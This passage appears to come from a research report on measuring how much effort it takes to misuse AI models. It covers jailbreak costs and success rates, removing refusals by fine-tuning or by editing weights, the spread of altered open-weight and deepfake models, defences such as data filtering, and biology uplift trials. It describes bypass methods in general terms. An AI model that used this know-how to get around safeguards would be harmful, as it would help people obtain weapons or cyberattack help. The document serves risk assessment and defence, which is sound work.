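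The technical results don't support the summary's further claim that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain tested. A jailbreak had to work in only one domain to count towards the $58 average, and no candidate was universal for biological requests on Grok 4.5. An assessor who quotes a price should say which domain it covers and whether it is an average or the expected cost of a first success.

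The "over $14,200" entries are minimum costs, given where no candidate worked. The usual formula would then divide by zero, so the researchers used a statistical limit on the success rate instead. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 would work. At that rate, an attacker would have to try at least 333 candidates on average, and the price of trying that many is the minimum cost. The true cost could be $15,000 or $15 million, or the pool might contain no working candidate.

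The $14,200 minimum applies only to someone who searches at random among the same kinds of building blocks. Someone with a better idea might spend $20. The minimum is the same for Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol and the biological domain on the two weaker models, so it can't show which of these is best defended. Still, the appendix figures alone show a large gap between the models. Getting past Grok's safeguards in its cheapest domain cost $102, about 1/140 of the minimum for Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol.

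### What the dollar figures leave out

The biggest omission from these prices is labour, since they cover only what the provider charges for attempts. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which a team of specialists built. The summary says that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not a market price. The $58 figure is therefore what an additional search costs somebody who has the tools and the skill to run them. To estimate the cost of a first search, an assessor would have to add the time needed to collect the building blocks, write the software and check the answers.

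The formula also omits the cost of being banned. The researchers sent several hundred thousand prompts, many openly about weapons. A provider with good monitoring would probably notice an ordinary customer doing the same. If the customer then needed a new identity and payment card to get back in, that might easily cost more than the attempts.

Other choices make the models' safeguards look stronger than they are. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost. These attacks repeatedly change a prompt based on the model's responses, and the researchers note that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. They also tested the models only in direct conversations through the developer interface, not as agents that carry out tasks over many steps. Separately, they didn't check whether the answers were accurate, which affects how much a user gains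 from a jailbreak.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the cost estimates. When the researchers varied the settings of their formula, the median cost ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok and from $285 to about $3,300 for Gemini. But Grok was always the cheapest to get past, Gemini was always second, and Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol always stayed in the strongest group.

Google DeepMind's head of AGI safety and alignment, Rohin Shah, replied that nobody should treat the results as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security. He is right, and the researchers themselves call their standard a minimum and warn that passing it doesn't make a model secure. But this objection weakens a good result more than a bad one. A model that withstands 1,500 candidates may still fail against the next, whereas one that fails against 231 of 500 has a weakness whatever else a fuller assessment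 might find. Two competitors' models withstood the same candidates, so the defences needed were already in commercial use.

### The chance that one attempt succeeds

Newer models have since replaced several of those in the July study. For the latest models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. Gray Swan is a company that tests AI models and runs public contests to break them. Its tests for chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models and include both single prompts and longer conversations. The table shows three models added in November 2026 and the number of attempts needed for at least a 50% chance that one succeeds.

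| Model | Chemical misuse: chance per attempt | Tries for even odds | Biological misuse: chance per attempt | Tries for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 12 | 6.2% | 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 30 | 3.3% | 21 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 50 | 2.9% | 24 |

As with repeated plain requests, the calculation assumes that the tries are independent. Twelve tries at a 5.7% success rate, or 50 tries at 1.4%, then give a 51% chance of at least one success. A patient person could therefore succeed within an afternoon even if the success rate per try is very low.

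All three models did slightly worse on biological misuse than on chemical misuse, although companies defend especially heavily against biological misuse. The two sets of requests may differ in difficulty. The chance of success per attempt also isn't comparable with FAR.AI's results, because one successful attempt gets a harmful answer to one request, while a universal jailbreak works on most requests in a domain.

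In practice the attempts are not independent, partly because of bans. Suppose every failed attempt carries a 5% chance of losing the account. A user whose attempts succeed 5.7% of the time has about a 55% chance of getting a harmful answer before being banned, while a user whose attempts succeed 1.4% of the time has only a 22% chance. The first user would need about two accounts on average and the second between four and five. Even a fairly unreliable ban system therefore adds a lot of protection to a model that is already hard to break, especially if the provider also makes new accounts hard to open.

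If a provider patches a weakness after the first few successes, the chance of success per attempt also falls for everyone who relies on that weakness. Without a patch, someone who finds a working method can reuse it immediately, so their next attempt is much more likely to succeed than their first.

Attempts to get past a model's safeguards are far from independent, as results from Gray Swan's November 2026 contest show. Over 12 days, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the models and succeeded 157,308 times, or on 2.8% of attempts. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance of success, a person who sent 100 messages would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants sent an average of more than 1,200 messages each, yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Some of the others may have sent a few messages and left. But those who succeeded did so an average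 of 133 times each, which suggests that much of the total came from people who found something that worked and kept using it.

A contest average also depends on which models are included. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An assessor should use the figure for the particular model and harm, and check what the testers counted as an attempt. The contest counted each message as an attempt, while other tests can count a whole conversation as one.

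### From fifteen minutes to thousands of hours

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is close to the bottom of the range. Struppek and colleagues developed two jailbreaks besides the one they copied. These took about 45 and 150 minutes, and each worked on 99.6% of requests. All three methods succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. The researchers say low-skill attackers could use these methods. This is plausible for the copied jailbreak, but for the other two it is an inference from how simple the methods are, because the researchers carried out the attacks themselves.

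The copied jailbreak is the most worrying of the three. It had been public since the previous version of the model, and the developer had either not tried to block it or failed. A patch would also protect only the developer's own service, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro is open-weight.

Six months later FAR.AI found the same pattern in another Chinese model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model answered 0.3% of harmful requests when testers asked directly, and as many as 99.4% when they used one short piece of reusable text. If a developer published only the first figure, the model would look like one of the safest available.

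Bounty programmes, in which developers pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, are at the other end of the range. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran for an early version of the filters that now protect its models. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make a model answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 the company put an improved version online for anyone to attack. This time 339 people spent about 3,700 hours, and four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

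The 3,700-hour total for that system includes the work of everybody who failed, and averages about 11 hours per participant, so it doesn't measure how long a universal jailbreak takes. Pooled hours are a useful measure of how much scrutiny a defence has withstood, but one talented person may need only a small part of the total. They also go out of date quickly, as automated attacks have since beaten defences as strong as these.

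The companies behind the strongest models in FAR.AI's test had spent more than a year building layers of defence. Timm and colleagues trace this work to Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT Agent two months later. The range in effort, from 15 minutes to thousands of hours, therefore mostly reflects how much each company has invested, and a company with weak safeguards could strengthen them by copying methods its competitors have already made public.

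### From an expert's effort to a novice's

Most of these measurements come from experts, but assessors often worry most about novices. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than an expert to develop an attack like the one that took 7 hours. It doesn't say how much longer, so any multiplier an assessor applied to the expert's time would be a guess.

A fixed multiplier is also wrong because it implies that every novice eventually succeeds. An expert knows which methods to try, can tell a near miss from a dead end, and notices when an answer is evasive. A novice who lacks these skills may give up. About three-quarters of the people in Gray Swan's contest never succeeded, even though they had chosen to enter a contest about breaking AI models. A better measure is the share of novices who succeed within a given time, such as a weekend or a month.

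FAR.AI's comparison of random and expert-built candidates gives a rough idea of how much experience helps. On Grok 4.5, someone choosing at random would need about 16 candidates to find a universal jailbreak, while the expert would need fewer than 2. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers are about 56 and 2. But the comparison covers only one expert, and the random search used the same building blocks and software as the expert, which a real novice would not start with. The comparison also gives no ratio for the two strongest models, because neither approach found a universal jailbreak on them.

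The time experts take to find a jailbreak is more useful for estimating when one will first exist. If a skilled person needs 7 hours and hundreds of skilled people are trying, someone will probably have one within days of a model's release. How much effort a novice then needs depends on whether the finder shares it, how easily the novice can find it, and how soon the provider blocks it. All three factors favoured the novice with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 15 minutes is a reasonable estimate of the effort. If a provider patches public jailbreaks every day, the novice may have to find a new one, buy one privately, or use a weaker model.

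Because users can switch models, an assessor should also consider the safeguards on other available models. A novice whose chemical question was refused by Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 could have tried Grok 4.5. If the weaker model can do the task, its safeguards largely determine how much effort the novice needs. The stronger model's safeguards matter mainly for tasks that only it can do.

The most direct solution is to test novices. An assessor could recruit people with no experience of jailbreaking, give each of them the same budget and number of hours, let them search the internet, and leave the provider's bans and patches in place. The results should include everyone who failed. If 4 people in 40 succeed within 20 hours, their average time might be 9 hours, but that figure would leave out the 90% who didn't succeed in 20. The assessor should also record how each of the four succeeded.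 If they all copied the same public jailbreak, a single patch or a newly posted jailbreak could change the result overnight.

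## Measuring the cost of retraining or altering a model

A user who can't find a prompt that gets past a model's refusals may be able to train the refusals away. Anyone can do this to an open-weight model. A customer can also do it to a hosted model if the provider sells fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. An assessor measures the money, hours and skill this takes, as with a jailbreak. But someone who alters a downloaded model only has to do this once, because no provider can patch their copy.

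### Why a little training undoes so much

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge of subjects like weapons and hacking in place, so someone who wants harmful answers only has to undo that training.

In 2023, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat on only ten harmful examples. They report in Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) that both models then answered a wide range of harmful requests, including requests about bombs and malware, which the examples hadn't covered. Ten examples on other subjects can't teach a model to write malware, so the models must already have had that knowledge.

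Users can also edit a model's weights directly, without retraining it. Stokel-Walker explains that in 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Removing that part made models much more willing to answer.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared removing refusals by fine-tuning with removing them by directly editing the model. Fine-tuning typically lowered the scores of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while direct editing hardly changed their quality. An assessor who tries only fine-tuning may therefore conclude that removing refusals badly damages a model, when direct editing would have left its abilities largely intact.

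Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. In the 2023 experiment, training on popular, harmless datasets made the models answer more harmful requests, though the effect was smaller. A company that fine-tunes a model to handle customer complaints and doesn't retest it may unknowingly deploy a model with weakened refusals.

### From 20 cents to $1,200

Published prices for removing refusals go back to the 2023 experiment, which cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The Badllama 3 project followed in 2024 with a much larger model. Two figures for leading open-weight models date from 2026. *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* gives one for Kimi K2.5, from an evaluation by researchers at several institutions. Vonk (2026) gives the other in *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post about Fasano and colleagues' analysis of GLM-5.3.

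| Year | Model | How the testers altered it | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (hosted) | Fine-tuning on 10 examples through OpenAI's service | Less than $0.20 |
| 2024 | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | Changing downloaded weights | Less than $2.50, in minutes |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Fine-tuning downloaded weights | Less than $500 of computing |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Removing refusals from downloaded weights | About $1,200 |

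The price has probably risen because models have grown, and bigger models take more computing to retrain. But $1,200 is only 4% of the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow their hypothetical novice. It is also less than a tenth of the minimum cost that FAR.AI estimated for finding a jailbreak by random search on the best-defended hosted models.

For that money, the user gets a very compliant and capable model. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of Anthropic's tests after the researchers removed its restrictions. Vonk reports that in a separate capability test, the model built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders, succeeded in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

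Dollar prices don't measure skill, which used to be the bigger obstacle. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of altered models on Hugging Face, people who removed refusals before November 2025 needed a working knowledge of a model's internals. Then a free program reduced the job to a single command. People published about 89 newly altered models a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts publishing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

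The program accounted for a little over half of the new models. People made about 155 a month in other ways, well above the earlier 89, so the program doesn't explain the whole increase. But an assessor should still treat the expertise needed to alter a small or medium-sized model as close to nil.

The largest models are harder to alter. The software that Dombrowski and colleagues built can alter models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a machine with eight high-end data-centre processors. They had to write separate code to retrain Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and they couldn't make the direct edit to it at all. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that, when a model is at the frontier, the need for computing and expertise concentrates this risk among well-resourced actors.

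Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, co-wrote that framework, but its own model is a poor example of the argument because few people would call somebody with $1,200 well-resourced. The argument is stronger for running such a model, which takes far more hardware than an ordinary person owns, though a user can rent the hardware by the hour. Tse and colleagues also concede that ordinary users needn't do the difficult work, because a professional team can strip the safeguards and release the result to everyone.

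### Buying the retraining from a provider

Stanford HAI wrote in January 2024 that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered a fine-tuning service or had announced one. Screening the training examples can fail to stop users from fine-tuning a model for harm. In the 2023 experiment, between 10 and 100 examples that were not explicitly harmful, and that moderation tools did not flag, were enough to make a model answer a broad range of harmful requests.

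Both screening and attacks have improved since then. In 2025, researchers at FAR.AI reported that models they had fine-tuned through the services of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would comply with requests about weapons and cyberattacks, despite the companies' moderation. Casper and colleagues still list detecting disguised harmful training data as an open problem. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that fine-tuning services can override a hosted model's safeguards.

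The provider can still apply its usual filters and bans to a retrained model, so a model that no longer refuses may be hard to misuse. An assessor should therefore send harmful requests to the retrained model through the same interface a customer would use, rather than only check whether the provider accepts the training examples.

Services also change quickly. Providers add and withdraw models, and may ask for more proof of identity before they allow training on the newest ones. The 20-cent price from 2023 applies to a model and a screening system that are both long out of date. A useful record therefore gives the date, the models on offer, what the provider required of customers, how many training datasets it rejected, and whether it noticed the misuse afterwards.

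### The safety gap

The risk added by removing a model's refusals depends on what the model can do without them. A model that can't answer chemistry questions correctly is hardly more dangerous once it stops refusing them. Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI use "safety gap" to mean the difference between a model's dangerous capabilities with and without its safeguards.

Measuring this directly would require realistic dangerous questions, together with correct answers written by experts. As far as the researchers know, no such test exists, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They therefore multiply two things that are easier to measure:

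*effective dangerous capability = share of harmful requests the model complies with × share of related knowledge questions it gets right*

The 1,111 harmful requests concern biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The knowledge questions come from a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions in the same three fields. Models rarely refuse these questions because they are harmless in themselves, so the score measures a model's knowledge separately from its tendency to refuse.

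The researchers tested five Llama-3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The original models typically complied with less than 5% of the biology requests, and the altered models with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards barely changed the knowledge scores, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest.

Suppose that removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model. The small model's effective capability then rises from 0.03 to 0.52, and the large model's from 0.04 to 0.81. An assessor who tests only the released versions would find the two almost equally safe and miss nearly all of the gap that appears between them without safeguards.

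The published measure probably understates how fast the gap widens, because it does not correct for random guessing, which gets 25% right on a test with four options. The correction lowers the smallest model's score from 55% to about 40%, and the largest model's from 85% to about 80%. The largest model's corrected score is therefore roughly twice the smallest's, while its raw score is only about one and a half times as high.

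The gap also widened with size in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 only partly fit the pattern, because it already complied much more often than other Llama models before anyone altered it. This evidence covers only two model families, and neither had safeguards designed to survive retraining.

Multiplying the two shares also assumes that a model is as good at dangerous tasks as at harmless questions about the same field. Dombrowski and colleagues accept that the result may be too high if the model is worse at the dangerous tasks. Picking the right option from four is easier than writing instructions that a beginner could follow. The safety gap is therefore a good way to compare models and decide which need closer study, but it measures neither uplift nor the probability of harm.

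### Twenty photographs and fifteen minutes

Retraining image models has become easy enough for ordinary users. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examines altered image models on two distribution sites, Hugging Face and Civitai, to find "deepfake variants", which are models fine-tuned to produce pictures of one identifiable person.

*Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025) counts nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants, mostly on Civitai. 96% of them depicted women, from global celebrities to social media users with small followings. Many were labelled with terms such as "porn" or "nude", although the sites' rules forbade sexual images of people who hadn't consented. Making a variant could take as few as 20 pictures of the person, a consumer-grade computer and 15 minutes of processing.

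People had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. If every variant took 15 minutes to make, processing them all took roughly 8,750 hours, or about two seconds per download. This excludes the time people spent choosing photographs and learning the method, but even an hour of work per variant would add only about eight seconds per download.

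Copying affects some victims more than others. A model variant that generates images of a famous actress is useful to thousands of strangers, so one person's work supplies all of them. Someone who wants to humiliate a former classmate will rarely find a finished variant and has to make one. The effort required gives the classmate some protection, but it amounts to collecting 20 photographs and spending a quarter of an hour, which doesn't much protect anyone with a public profile.

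The download figure is also only a rough measure of use, because one person can download many variants, some people never use what they download, and a single variant can produce any number of images. The study covered only public models on well-known sites, so it doesn't measure what people share in private. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

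On 27 May 2025, less than three weeks after publishing their results, the researchers welcomed Civitai's commitment to remove all deepfakes of identifiable people, though this can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

### Thousands of language models without refusals

People share altered language models in much the same way. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of their use in cybercrime, identified 11,598 among more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face. The number of new ones each month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. They had 15,461 downloads each on average, which implies about 179 million in total. The ten most downloaded each had more than 2.5 million, so a few popular models account for much of the total, and a typical altered model has probably had far fewer downloads than the average.

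Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 original models without refusals and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. These counts are approximate because an AI model sorted the search results and nobody checked its decisions against human judgments. They also shouldn't be added to the counts in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, because the two studies overlap in time and searched differently.

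Repackaged copies make the models very hard to withdraw. If a site deletes an original, the copies remain under other accounts and on other sites. Only 24% of the people who remove refusals also repackage the results. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of these accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs says further copies of those models remain in circulation.

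Hugging Face removes some altered models. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for cyberattacks, according to Stokel-Walker. The same creator still offered another altered GLM-5.3, which anybody could download after accepting some conditions, and claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face didn't respond when asked why it had removed one model marketed for attacks and not others. Its rules prohibit models designed for malicious hacking, but they don't clearly cover models that have only had their refusals removed.

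10a Labs also found 1,643 publicly shared programs that use or recommend one of these models, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. People were publishing about 30 such programs a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, when altered models were becoming much easier to install but several months before a single command could remove a model's refusals. This timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that misuse depends more on how easily people can copy and run an altered model than on how many altered models there are.

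Copying therefore costs a user almost nothing, but running the copy may cost more. Of the altered models and copies in the survey, 41% have between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards. In the tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, models of this size had a smaller safety gap than the largest ones. The altered models that are easiest to run thus tend to contain the least knowledge. A user who wants a frontier model without refusals has to rent hardware or pay someone who already runs one.

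### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If retraining works because the model still has the dangerous knowledge, developers can defend against it by filtering that knowledge out of the text they train on. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, did this for knowledge related to biological weapons. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, and that the filtered model resisted thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights on a batch of examples. The filter also removed many harmless documents.

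Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences available. To restore the missing knowledge, a user has to find enough of the dangerous material to train on. For a novice, this could be much harder than paying for the computing, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle it would be.

Filtering has worked best for removing whole fields of science. It has been less reliable for narrower scientific topics, and it does much less to make a model refuse harmful requests. It may also be unsuitable for hacking, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to find flaws and to fix them. OpenAI tried a form of filtering on its open-weight model gpt-oss, but it was ineffective. Results seem to depend heavily on the details of the method, and developers seldom publish how much they filtered.

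Another weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information that was left out of its training. In *Deep Ignorance*, a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a text containing the answer. Modern models can search the web on their own, so a filtered model with a search tool may recover some of the information the developer removed. Human experts find better answers online than beginners do, and models with more knowledge of a subject may also search better, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this on large models. An assessor should therefore test a filtered model with search switched on.

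### Making refusals harder to remove

Other researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. They train a model so that later harmful training fails, takes much longer or ruins the model's other abilities. Papers that introduce these methods often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In their review, Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

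Two studies support this. *TamperBench* (2026) tested a range of models and defences against the same set of attacks, because earlier papers had each chosen their own, and found current defences largely unsuccessful. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) tested five defences against fine-tuning. Two leading ones assume that an attacker must use fine-tuning to make the model harmful. The study therefore also tested simple, well-known methods that involve no training, including direct edits to the weights, and found the defences susceptible.

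Developers could presumably block those methods too, but the economics would still favour the attacker. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Suppose a new defence raised the cost of removing a model's refusals a hundredfold, from $50 to $5,000. This would put off most people working alone. But if one person pays the $5,000 and shares the result with 1,000 others, the cost comes to about $5 each. A defence has to stop the most capable person willing to share, not just the average user, to keep altered copies out of circulation.

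An assessor should give a developer little credit for tamper-resistance unless outsiders have attacked the model with several methods, including ones the developer didn't prepare for. Published results also depend on how carefully the attackers worked. Small changes in their settings can decide whether a defence holds, so one failed attack is weak evidence of tamper-resistance.

### Retraining a model for harm before release

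If the safeguards on an open-weight model are easy to remove, its developer should measure how dangerous the model is without them before publishing the weights. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in 2025. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported such a test before release.

OpenAI's researchers went further than removing refusals and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They let it browse the web for biology and had it practise as an agent on hacking challenges for cybersecurity. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's own hosted models, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of dangerous capability in both areas. gpt-oss may have slightly extended what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to release the model.

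The comparisons make the test particularly useful because they provide a baseline for the retrained model's score. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also states that any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI's result has limits as well. The company chose the methods, the budget and the level that counted as dangerous, and it wanted to release the model. Its researchers are among the best at training models, so few criminals could have done better at the time. But later users have better tools and can connect the model to better search. "Worst case" means the worst that one strong team achieved by the summer of 2025. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever training methods, tools or the form of release change significantly. Once a model is public, outsiders may be the only ones with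 a reason to retest it.

An independent assessor can repeat most of this on a smaller scale. The first part is cheap. The assessor removes the refusals both by fine-tuning and by a direct edit, then records the cost, the hours, the skill of the person who did it and any loss of quality. The assessor should also check whether somebody has already shared an altered copy, because the next user would then only have to download it and have the hardware to run it. The assessor should keep any altered model they make on an isolated machine and delete it afterwards.

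Training for extra capability is more expensive, and outside teams are unlikely to match a developer's budget. An assessor can instead train the model several times with increasing budgets, such as $100, $1,000 and $10,000, and see how its scores change. If the scores level off after $1,000, spending more on the same method would probably add little. If they are still rising at $10,000, the assessor has found only a lower limit on the capability that training can add, and should report it as one.

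## Measuring what the configured model adds to a user's abilities

To measure how much a model helps a user, an assessor has to give the model to some people, withhold it from others, and compare what they achieve. Researchers call this an uplift trial. The trial is needed because a model's willingness to answer doesn't show how much it helps, and test scores measure the model's knowledge rather than what a particular person can do with it.

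### How an uplift trial works

The assessor chooses a threat actor and recruits people who resemble them. For a lone offender, these might be students with little laboratory experience. A computer then randomly assigns each person to the model or the baseline, which is usually the internet without AI. If people chose for themselves, the most motivated might all pick the model, and the assessor would mistake the effect of their motivation for an effect of the model.

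Both groups then attempt the same task. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a safe task that needs similar skills. Graders score the results without knowing which group produced them. Careful researchers also publish their main outcome measure in advance, so that they can't try many comparisons and report the most striking one.

The result is the difference between the groups, with a range that shows how uncertain it is. Suppose 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 without it. The uplift is 10 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22. The model may have doubled the success rate or had no effect, and an assessor who reports only "no significant difference" or only "50% more successes" hides one of these possibilities.

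### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers gave 76 of them internet access with AI tools blocked, and gave the other 77 internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

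Before random assignment, all participants received four hours of training in using AI, but no biology training apart from safety. The researchers set goals without explaining how to reach them, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

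| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | −1 (−9 to +6) |
| Growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | +14 (−2 to +29) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | +17 (+2 to +33) |

On the main outcome, people with models were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without them. The confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Success rates were higher with models in four of the five separate tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner.

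The result for regular attenders is statistically significant, but it's weaker evidence than that suggests. People decide whether to keep coming, so a comparison of those who stayed is no longer fully randomized. The result also comes from one of many comparisons, a few of which will usually look significant by chance.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. When they split the work into 22 stages, the completion rate was higher in the group with models at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the same people went through the stages in sequence and a few strong participants could raise many of the figures at once.

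The trial is good evidence against a very large uplift for people like these using mid-2025 models, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

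The forecasters didn't expect the danger to rise in proportion to the uplift found in a future trial. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports their prediction that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the study found a fivefold uplift.

### Larger gains on paper

Trials of written and computer-based work have found much more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, some taking up to 13 hours. Ten people without a science background alternated between using models and using the internet alone. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did a single coding task under one of the two conditions.

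Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Experts using only the internet had attempted four of the eight sets, and the novices with models beat them on three of those. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the novices' extra time may explain some of their lead.

The largest gain on any single set of problems was about fourfold, and a simple ratio of average scores across all eight sets should be lower than that. The figure of 4.16 may therefore be a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the change in the success rate when success is fairly common.

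The UK AI Security Institute asked people without expertise to write a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people with leading models as for people with only the internet (odds ratio 4.7, confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are successes divided by failures, so the uplift implied by an odds ratio depends on how often people succeed without the model. Suppose 20 in 100 people succeed with the internet alone, which gives odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 4.7 raises those odds to about 1.18, or 54 successes in 100, an uplift of 34 points. If only 2 in 100 succeed with the internet alone, the same odds ratio raises the number to about 9, an uplift of 7 points. An assessor therefore needs the success rates behind an odds ratio to judge the uplift.

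### Why paper and bench differ

These results don't contradict those from the laboratory, because the tasks test different things. In a written task, a novice can copy the model's answer into the answer box, so the score partly measures the model. In the laboratory, even a novice who has the model's answer must keep living cells free of contamination, judge by eye whether they look healthy, and notice when something has gone wrong.

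Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how to hold an instrument, which is hard to convey in text. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to AI models came to think the models were helping them less, while those without access became more convinced that AI would have helped.

Novices also have trouble spotting a model's mistakes. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than participants without them, but both groups' requests were correct about as often. Novices discovered the errors only when the experiment failed, perhaps days later, though an expert might have caught them earlier.

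A model can also help with every step of a laboratory project and still leave most novices unable to finish, because one failure can undo all the earlier work. Suppose a project has three tasks and a novice has an independent 40% chance of completing each. About 6 in 100 novices would finish. A model that raised each chance to 45% would increase this to about 9 in 100.

The UK AI Security Institute's laboratory studies are more worrying. The institute reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model, and that heavier users were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link for growing cells. Neither finding shows how heavier use affects success, because determined people may both ask more questions and practise more.

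### Eight hours against a test network

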